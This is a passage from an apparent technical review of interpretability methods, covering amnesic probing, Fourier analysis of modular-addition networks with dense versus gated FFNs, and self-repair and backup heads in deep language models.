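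On this task and a second one on combining permutations, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Removing the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. Most of the models needed the information, although the single-direction test had made it look unnecessary.

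The exception was one training run in which removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance, but the model still solved the task. The information had been linearly readable at that layer, but the model could solve the task without it in that form.

Repeated removal can delete too much. On a task with nested brackets, it removed 100 of the 128 directions in a layer. Removing 100 random directions was enough to lower the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 59%, so we can learn little about the brackets from this result. Histogram models also have vectors of length 128, so the same could happen with them.

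*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared repeated removal with mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than repeated removal, so the harm could not be attributed to the missing information. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. Mean projection removes the differences between the average vectors of the classes. In the example with (y, y), the averages differ along the direction (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes both copies of y. With ten possible counts, mean projection removes at most nine directions.

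A good test of the label "relation-style" would be to remove the count from r_1 by mean projection, run the FFN on the result, and compare the drop in accuracy with that from removing nine random directions. If the dense model or the MoE could still count, its FFN would not need the count that the probe reads, and the label would be wrong for that design. If accuracy collapsed only when the count was removed, the label would be much better supported. Jiang points out that even this result would show only that the model needs those directions, not where the computation happens.

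### When every probe scores 100%

A probe after the FFN can read the count at least 99.5% of the time in every histogram model, so its scores cannot distinguish the designs. Only the scores after attention show that the models work differently.

The same problem affects comparisons between layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full vectors of Chameleon-7B scored 100% in all 32 layers, although the effect of interventions was concentrated around one early layer. Jiang found that ties at 100% can also make results look unstable. In a four-layer model, the "best" layer for the probe was sometimes the second-to-last and sometimes the last. Removing the probe's direction eliminated 12% to 14% of the above-chance accuracy in one of these layers and none in the other, so the result depended on how the tie was broken.

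Moving the probe to an earlier point can help, as it does for histogram counting, but it does not help on modular addition, where probes score 100% on every part of the GLU that Smithline and Mascioli tested. Any difference between the designs must therefore be in how they store the information.

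## Fourier analysis: in what form the computation is stored

The dense model and the GLU have almost identical no-FFN accuracies on modular addition (1.3% and 1.4%), but Fourier analysis can reveal a difference in how they store what they compute. The analysis treats the activation of a neuron (one hidden unit of the FFN) as a signal that varies with the correct answer, from 0 to 112, and measures how much of that signal is a single regular wave.

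### Adding numbers by adding angles

Addition modulo 113 wraps around at 113 the way an angle wraps around at 360 degrees. If the numbers from 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, each step is 3.19 degrees, so 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2, and 54.2 degrees is the position of 17, the correct answer to 60 + 70.

Nanda and colleagues discovered that one-layer transformers learn to use this fact. The model represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 in radians. The frequency k is the number of full turns that the angle makes as a goes from 0 to 113. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

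```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

The products on the right need nonlinear computation. To score a candidate answer c, the model combines the results with the cosine and sine of c's own angle:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
```

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is linear and the unembedding can do it. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other c.

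With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so the ranking is right but the margin is tiny. The model that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely combines five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6, since a number close to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another.

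*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

The evidence for waves in the original model is strong. A sum of five waves explained 95% of the variance in its logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

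### How later work revised the account

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the FFN computes the required products, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. It is easiest to follow if the activation function squares its input. Suppose a neuron receives a wave for each number, both shifted by the same phase φ. Squaring their sum gives:

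```
[cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)]² = 2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]
```

The last term is a wave in a + b, which neither input contained. The neuron then adds to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). This produces the wanted term, cos(w(a+b−c)), along with others that depend on φ. If three such neurons have phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the unwanted terms cancel, and the total is proportional to:

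```
cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

He and colleagues found this arrangement in trained networks with ordinary ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. The phases of the neurons at each frequency were spread almost evenly, and each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase. They describe the result as a majority vote among noisy neurons. In a transformer that works this way, attention only has to add the waves for the two numbers, and the FFN does all the nonlinear computation.

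The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) makes the signal weak for some pairs of numbers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already reported a similar weakness. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight. Both learned the task, but their logits followed different formulas:

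```
Clock:  cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

Attention helps to multiply the two numbers' waves in the Clock algorithm, but only averages their positions on the circle in the Pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 3 and 5 points towards 4, and doubling this gives the answer, 8. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is at the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies, each with its own circle, compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

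The test used to distinguish the algorithms measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.85 in the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 in the one with constant attention. If this interpretation is right, the two networks divide the computation between attention and the FFN differently, even though both solve the task.

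Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, these inputs filled a flat disc, as they would if attention had only added the two numbers' positions. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, the inputs would lie on a circle. This is more direct evidence than the logits about which computation happens in attention and which in the FFN, because it was measured before the FFN's nonlinearity. But the large difference in the logits still needs an explanation.

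A good fit to one formula does not establish which algorithm a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial Pizza logits and found that Clock-type waves still explained 81% of the logits' variance.

They also showed that the same algorithm can occupy very different numbers of neurons. In fully connected networks that add numbers modulo 31, they changed only how strongly training adjusts each neuron. The effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer rose from 154 to 254 out of 256, although the networks still used the same kind of waves. The average share of a neuron's input-weight power at its strongest frequency rose from 0.67 to 0.88. A change in how closely neurons match single frequencies therefore does not by itself show that the algorithm has changed.

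### Measuring one neuron

Fourier concentration is the share of a signal's power that lies at its strongest frequency. For a neuron in a modular addition model, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on all 12,769 questions and save the neuron's activation h(a, b) on each.
2. Average the activation over the 113 questions that have the same answer s.
3. Apply the discrete Fourier transform, which splits these 113 averages into a constant and 56 waves.
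4. Divide the power of the strongest wave by the total power of all the waves.

In symbols:

```
g(s)  = (1/113) Σ_a h(a, s − a)
G(k)  = Σ_s g(s) e^(−2πi ks/113)
concentration = max_k |G(k)|² / Σ_k |G(k)|²      for k = 1, ..., 56
```

Step 3 loses no information, because any list of 113 values can be written as a sum of such waves. The waves suit this task because adding a fixed number to every input shifts a wave without changing its frequency, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

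A pure wave has a concentration of 1. If the 113 averages were random noise, the strongest frequency would have about 8% of the power on average, so a concentration near 0.08 is no evidence of a wave. The minimum is 1/56, or about 0.02, when all frequencies are equally strong. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) constructs a case in which a neuron stops responding to any input during training and stays frozen at this minimum.

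The averaging in step 2 removes any part of the response that depends on a and b separately. A neuron whose response varies only with the wave for a averages to zero, even though its response is perfectly periodic. The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the signal, so a weak wave can have the same concentration as a strong one.

### Two waves, rotated by 45 degrees

Low concentration in every neuron does not mean that the waves are gone. Suppose an FFN has two neurons. The first carries a pure wave u at frequency 14, and the second carries an equally strong wave v at frequency 35. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

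```
h_1 = (u − v) / √2
h_2 = (u + v) / √2
```

| Neuron | Power at frequency 14 | Power at frequency 35 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated, first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rotated, second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rotating the neuron pair h_1 and h_2 into u = (h_1 + h_2)/√2 and v = (h_2 − h_1)/√2 preserves its information. If the matrix after the neurons reverses the rotation, the FFN's output doesn't change, so accuracy, no-FFN accuracy and the FFN's direct contribution to each logit stay the same. The two pairs differ only in tests on individual neurons, where removing one original neuron deletes a whole frequency but removing one rotated neuron damages both frequencies.

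Principal component analysis can often find waves that a rotation has mixed. It finds the combination of neurons whose activation varies most, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. An experimenter can then calculate the concentration of each combination as if it were a single neuron.

However, this would not work reliably in the example above, because the two waves are equally strong. Every combination of them varies equally, so the analysis could return any of them instead of u and v. If u were twice as large as v, it would have four times the power. Each rotated neuron would then have a concentration of 0.8, and the principal components would be exactly u and v, with a concentration of 1. A low concentration in a principal component can therefore mean that several waves have similar strengths.

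### Dense and gated designs compared

Smithline and Mascioli calculated both versions for all four designs, with five seeds each:

| Modular addition | Dense | GLU | MoE | MoE-GLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-FFN accuracy | 1.3% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Average concentration of single neurons | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Concentration of the first principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
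| Average over the first six components | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Variance in the first ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |

The GLU's neurons have half the average concentration of the dense model's, but the GLU's first principal component has a higher concentration than the dense model's. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that gating preserves the waves but rotates them from individual neurons into combinations of neurons. Just three of these combinations account for 96.5% of the variance in the GLU's activations.

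The evidence that gating lowers the concentration of single neurons is stronger in the designs with experts than in the comparison between the dense model and the GLU. The dense model exceeds the GLU by 0.17, but the 95% interval (Welch's method) is about −0.03 to 0.37, so this difference is not clear on its own. One dense model had a concentration of only 0.09, close to the level of noise, while the other four averaged about 0.40. Two of the five dense models never learned the task, which may explain the outlier. The MoE exceeds the MoE-GLU by 0.32, with an interval of about 0.18 to 0.46.

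The principal components, which are the main combinations of neurons, contain far more periodic structure than noise would produce. They consist mainly of a few frequencies and are not close to single waves. Their concentrations in the table are similar to the average of about 0.46 that a random mixture of five equally strong waves would have.

Rotation may not be the only reason single neurons score low. If a layer contained only five frequencies, one of them would hold at least a fifth of each neuron's power, so no rotation could reduce a neuron's concentration below 0.20. The GLU's average of 0.17 therefore requires at least six frequencies or some noise.

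Quiet neurons could supply that noise. The average counts every neuron equally, while the first principal components mainly reflect the neurons that vary most. In the standard version of Sager and colleagues' networks, 84 of the 256 neurons had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size. Their training method was different, so GLUs may have fewer quiet neurons. Weighting each neuron's concentration by its variance would show whether quiet neurons contribute to the noise.

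### What the gate does

A GLU neuron multiplies two signals, the gate and the up-projection. Smithline and Mascioli measured each signal separately, but only in models from one random seed:

| Signal (seed 42) | Average concentration of single neurons |
|---|---|
| Dense FFN | 0.443 |
| GLU, gate | 0.360 |
| GLU, up-projection | 0.371 |
| GLU, product of the two | 0.220 |

The GLU in this comparison has 340 hidden units, the same width as in the main table. Most of the drop occurs when the model multiplies the two signals. Smithline and Mascioli describe this as a rotation, but multiplication works differently. If the gate carries a wave at frequency j and the up-projection carries one at frequency k, their product contains two new waves:

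```
cos(js) cos(ks) = ½ cos((j − k)s) + ½ cos((j + k)s)
```

(Here s is the angle of the sum at frequency 1.) Two signals with a concentration of 1 can therefore give a product with a concentration of 0.5. If both have the same frequency, the product is a constant plus a wave at twice that frequency, and the concentration stays at 1. Multiplication can lower a neuron's concentration by creating frequencies that neither signal contained, which would also explain how the average could fall below 0.20. Comparing the strongest frequencies before and after the multiplication would show how often this happens.

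The up-projection is a linear function of the residual stream, so it cannot create a wave in a + b by itself. Any such wave in it must come from attention, whose weights depend on the two numbers. But concentration does not measure the size of a signal, so we cannot infer from the figure of 0.371 how much of the addition attention has done.

Individual neurons can respond periodically even in a gated FFN. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined a gated FFN in layer 18 of a Llama language model and found 28 neurons that were important for addition. Their average activation varied periodically with the sum, and neurons with the same period also wrote to the same periodic directions in the residual stream. The study selected these neurons because they were strongly connected to addition, so they may be much more regular than the average neuron in that layer.

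### Looking for waves in the weights

If the waves are still present in combinations of neurons, it should be possible to find them without looking at single neurons at all. Smithline and Mascioli tried this with the GLU's three weight matrices. Leaving out the activation function σ, they approximated each coordinate of the GLU's output as a sum of products of its inputs:

```
GLU(x)_i ≈ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk x_j x_k
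T_ijk    = Σ_m W_down[i,m] W_gate[m,j] W_up[m,k]
```

The sum over m includes every hidden unit, so T describes their combined effect. A singular value decomposition then extracts the ten strongest patterns of interaction between input coordinates. For each pattern V, the researchers used the embeddings to calculate its response to every pair of numbers, M(a, b) = E_a V E_bᵀ. They averaged these responses over pairs with the same sum and measured how concentrated the result was.

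The average was 0.38 ± 0.03 for the GLU and 0.39 ± 0.02 for the MoE-GLU, over five seeds each. The neurons in the same models had average concentrations of 0.07 and 0.18. The main table gives 0.17 and 0.16 instead, which suggests the weight analysis used a different set of trained models. The 0.38 should therefore be compared with 0.07, not 0.17.

Smithline and Mascioli regard this gap as a direct demonstration that the GLU's weights preserve the waves. That conclusion needs another control, because the calculation also uses the embeddings, which are themselves periodic. Suppose the embeddings contain waves at five equally strong frequencies and the pattern V is random. Averaging over pairs with the same sum removes every combination of two different frequencies, leaving only the five original frequencies. The expected concentration is then about 0.46, even though the GLU's weights contain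 no structure. With seven frequencies it would be about 0.37. Repeating the analysis with random GLU weights and the trained embeddings would show how much of the 0.38 comes from the GLU.

### When the spectrum misleads

Fourier analysis needs a task with a known cycle. Add-7 has no natural cycle, so Smithline and Mascioli grouped its inputs into a cycle of ten digits. They report average concentrations of 0.44 for a dense model and 0.07 for a GLU with 128 hidden units. A dense FFN with 128 hidden units scored 0.45, so having fewer neurons does not explain the GLU's low value.

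The figure of 0.07 is hard to interpret. A signal with ten values has only five frequencies apart from the constant, so the strongest must hold at least 20% of the power in those five. The 0.07 must therefore be a share of a different total, perhaps one that includes the constant. In that case, a neuron with a high average activation would score low however regular its wave was. If the single-neuron figures for modular addition also include the constant, part of the gap between them and the figures for the principal components is an artefact, because principal component analysis subtracts the average first.

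Even when the cycle is known, the result of Fourier analysis depends on the order of the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies numbers modulo a prime. None of the model's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its power at a single frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm.

The discrete logarithm of a number is the power to which a chosen base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2, because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2, and the logarithm of 6 is 3, because 3³ = 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the model can add the logarithms to get 5. The answer is then 5, because 3⁵ = 243 leaves 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. When the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, multiplication becomes addition around a circle. An analyst who tried only the usual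 numerical order would have concluded that the neurons did not use waves.

A model can also contain clear periodic patterns that it cannot use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every pretrained language model it examined, including models never trained specifically on arithmetic. In an LSTM, other variation obscured the periodic signal so much that the representations of numbers with different remainders overlapped.

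Researchers test whether a model uses its waves by removing them and measuring the change in loss. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions for these frequencies (a cosine and a sine for each) from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

Sager and colleagues added a control with random frequencies. Removing the six strongest frequencies from the inputs of their standard networks lowered test accuracy to 19%, compared with 62% after removing six random ones. Keeping only the six strongest preserved 86% accuracy, compared with 40% for six random ones. The networks therefore depend particularly on their strongest frequencies.

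The same test would be useful for the GLU, but the experimenter would have to remove each frequency from the whole activation vector. Removing neurons one at a time could damage many frequencies without fully removing any.

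## Deeper networks: when later layers compensate for the cut

In a one-layer model, nothing runs after the FFN, so removing it leaves every other component's output unchanged. In a language model with dozens of layers, removing a component changes the input to every later component, and some of them then produce different outputs. The accuracy that remains may come from these changed outputs rather than from what the remaining components computed before the cut.

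When later layers respond to an ablation by partly restoring the behaviour, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair, a difference between two runs of the same model, is easy to confuse with redistribution, which is a difference between two trained models.

### Telling the two apart

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing what a component adds directly to the correct token's logit with what happens to that logit after the cut:

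```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct contribution
```

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

An experimenter can obtain the same quantity from two ablated runs. In one, every later component keeps its output from the intact run. In the other, the later components are free to recompute. The example below uses invented numbers for two deep models, with the correct answer's lead over its rival as the score:

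| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 5 | 5 |
| Direct contribution of one FFN | 3 | 1 |
| Margin without it, later components frozen | 2 | 4 |
| Margin without it, later components free | 4 | 4 |

After an ordinary ablation, both models have a margin of 4. In model B, the other components already supplied all 4 in the intact run. In model A, they supplied only 2, and the other 2 appeared after the cut. Only the frozen run shows this difference.

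Like direct logit attribution, the frozen run misses what an FFN does by preparing information for later layers, so both runs are necessary.

Redundant components can also keep an answer correct without later layers compensating for the cut. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that, with such redundancy, every component can look dispensable when an experimenter removes them one at a time.

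### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and recorded how much every later layer contributed to the original answer.

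Removing an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute much more. It also made the late FFNs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lower it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

One earlier explanation for this compensation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy. But the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as the general cause.

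McGrath and colleagues also described two simple mechanisms that could hide a cut. Let a component output x, which equals the input u in the intact model, and let a later component add f to it, so that the result is y = x + f:

```
erasure:      f = −x                                 y is 0 before and after the cut
self-repair:  f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise  y is u before and after the cut
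```

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. In erasure, the later component is already cancelling x's effect and stops when x is removed. In self-repair, in this narrow sense, the later component contributes nothing until x is removed. The two main accounts from 2026 differ on which mechanism better describes real networks.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In several model families, later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had supported the correct token even raised that token's logit.

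Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, which amplifies the remaining contributions when the final vector gets shorter. By a rough estimate, this amplification alone restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution. The replacement value affects how often the vector shrinks. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it shrank on all the examined tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resampling.

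Another part of self-repair comes from individual FFN neurons that behave like the erasure example. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last FFN made up for at least 10% of the removed head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

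### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small's circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) for naming the indirect object. In this task, which earlier experiments also used, the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. Three primary heads copy that name to the output, and researchers have identified eight backup heads that can do the same.

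*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This margin is 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed one at a time | Drop when removed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing the three heads that do most of the copying reduces the margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing the backup heads alone reduces it by about as much. Only removing both groups together causes a large drop, 1.9 times the sum of the separate drops, whereas for random sets of eleven heads the joint effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects.

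The direct contributions to the margin show where the compensation comes from. The fourth row below is the remainder after subtracting the heads:

| Source | Intact | Primary heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

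The backup heads supply only about half of the recovery. The rest comes from heads outside that group, whose combined contribution towards the right name went from negative in the intact model to slightly positive after the cut. Part of the increase in both groups may come from the final normalisation, since each column uses the scale from its own run.

Freezing the backups confirms that their response matters. With the primary heads ablated, holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 they had gained, perhaps because the components that could still change responded to the freezing.

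### How to find a backup that looks idle

A backup can be impossible to recognise in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let b be the backup's activation, normally 1:

```
logits = base + [ q + (1 − q) b ] w
```

Here w is the pattern of logits that produces the answer. When q = 1, the term with b vanishes, so setting b to 0 changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A useless component would give the same results. When q = 0, the backup supplies all of w, while a useless component still does nothing.

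The remedy is to measure each head twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed, and to rank heads by how much their effect grows:

```
score(u) = size(z_S − z_Su) − size(z_0 − z_u)
size(v)  = average over prompts of  Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²      with v̄ = Σ_i p_i v_i
```

The z's are the model's logits: z_0 intact, z_u without head u, z_S without the primary heads, and z_Su without either. The probabilities p_i come from the intact model, so changes count most for tokens to which it gave high probability. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the measured size. Subtracting the second size removes any importance the head already had in the intact model.

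In GPT-2 small, this score separated the eight known backup heads from the other candidates at 0.941, where chance is 0.5. The best attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over attribution comes from the subtraction. Still, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups.

The result also depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in how much damage removing them did. When they removed these trios instead, the score fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

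The intact model is more informative than this comparison suggests. Ranking its heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the primary heads reached 0.93, so the known backups are clearly detectable before any ablation. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of each head by itself.

Evidence from other models is weaker. Eight of them were tested on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Removing four primary heads and ten more selected by the score always did more damage than removing the same four and ten random heads. But a gradient score from the intact model selected heads that did 6.86 times as much damage as random ones, averaged over the model families, compared with 6.70 times for the heads selected by measuring twice. The advantage of measuring twice is therefore well established only for the known backups in GPT-2 small.

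### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that later components already respond to the removed component's signal in the intact model, with a fixed strength. On this account, the cut only removes the signal's effect on them, and they don't switch on because something broke.

The main experiment used pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, the researchers found one or two FFN neurons, which they call the core, that carried much of the signal. Replacing the core's value with its value from the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the total margin.

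They then varied this signal gradually. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a' its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to any value v amounts to a dose λ:

```
m = (a + a') / 2
Δ = a' − a
λ(v) = 2 (m − v) / Δ
```

The model is intact at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the neuron carries no information about which statement the model received, and at λ = −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

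If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero in the run on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, an exaggerated signal for "False". With activations of 3.2 and 2.8, the dose would be −15. Zero ablation can thus add a strong wrong signal when the experimenter meant only to remove the right one, and the size of the error differs from pair to pair.

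To measure a later neuron's contribution at each dose, the researchers replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much margin was lost. They did the same for other directions in the weights, such as single output channels of attention heads. The contribution E of a direction r was close to a straight line:

```
E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ
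```

The constant own_r is the part of a direction's contribution to the right answer that does not depend on the core, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly the core influences that contribution. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

For one counterweight neuron in Gemma, the fitted values on true statements are own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73. The neuron therefore contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is removed and +0.40 when that signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact model with the one missing the core's signal would see the contribution rise by 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup, even though its sensitivity to the core never changed.

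Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 followed the law in the sense that their slopes were reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope alone is weak evidence for the law, because a component that stays flat and then switches on halfway also has one. Better evidence comes from lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, which predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the straight line approximates a smooth response.

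The strength of the influence is also partly visible in the weights. In each model, directions whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the claim that the influence exists before any ablation.

The law holds only for λ between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond that range. The main experiment covers one kind of question and one answer position. The researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about networks in general.

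They repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three primary heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. The head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict had by far the largest slope, −0.89. It is one of the 133 "other heads" above, and its release may explain much of that group's share of the recovery.

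### What would decide between the accounts

Both accounts predict that ordinary ablation will underestimate the primary heads, and both allow the compensation to be gradual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by weakening the primary heads in steps, then removing one backup head and recording the further drop in the margin:

| Share of the primary heads' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
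|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further drop from removing a backup (average) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, as expected under the dose account. The idle backup in the proof also behaves this way if q can take values between 0 and 1, because removing it has an effect of (1 − q)w, which is linear in q. A component can look idle in the intact model because its own contribution and the influence of the primary heads cancel exactly. So "dormant backup" and "counterweight" may describe the same thing.

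A component that did not respond to a small weakening of the primary heads, and became active only past a threshold, would distinguish the accounts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* accepts that such a component would refute its explanation wherever it occurred. Averages cannot rule it out, because eight heads that switch on at different points would together also produce a nearly straight line. The test needs many small doses and a separate curve for each head, preferably on single prompts.

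Head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small would be a good place to start. Its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when the co-ablation experiment removed all three primary heads. In the main dose analysis, it showed no measurable response to changes in two of them. It looks as if the head responds only once enough primary heads are removed, but the experiments changed different numbers of heads and used different measures of contribution. With a different definition of the reference run, all ten heads, including this one, responded to the dose. Applying both measures to the same intervention would show whether the disagreement is real.

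The methods also tend to detect different parts of the compensation. A head that pushes against the answer, but does so less after the cut, has a smaller effect, so the co-ablation score ranks it low. On the dose axis, the same head shows up as compensating strongly. For a study of redistribution, it would be safest to measure both.

### How stable and specific circuits are

A list of important components can mislead because of self-repair or because of the choice of components to examine. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit can harm a task almost as much as removing its own. They also asked whether a circuit stays the same from one example to the next and whether finer units are more specific. For each example, they ranked components with two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in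 the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

| Units and method | Share of an example's list that lies in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole FFNs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole FFNs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single FFN neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single FFN neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

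Circuits made of heads and whole FFNs are consistent but barely specific, while those made of neurons are specific but share few neurons between examples. In Gemma-2-2B, learned features gave results similar to those for neurons, so using a finer unit does not automatically produce circuits that are both consistent and specific.

FFNs are the main reason the coarse circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them FFNs. Removing an FFN in such a model probably damages some general function that every task needs, so low accuracy afterwards is poor evidence that the FFN did the computation under study. Arithmetic was a partial exception, because removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

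The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. On a scale from 0 to 1, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing circuits from two models is therefore meaningful only if the same method produced both.

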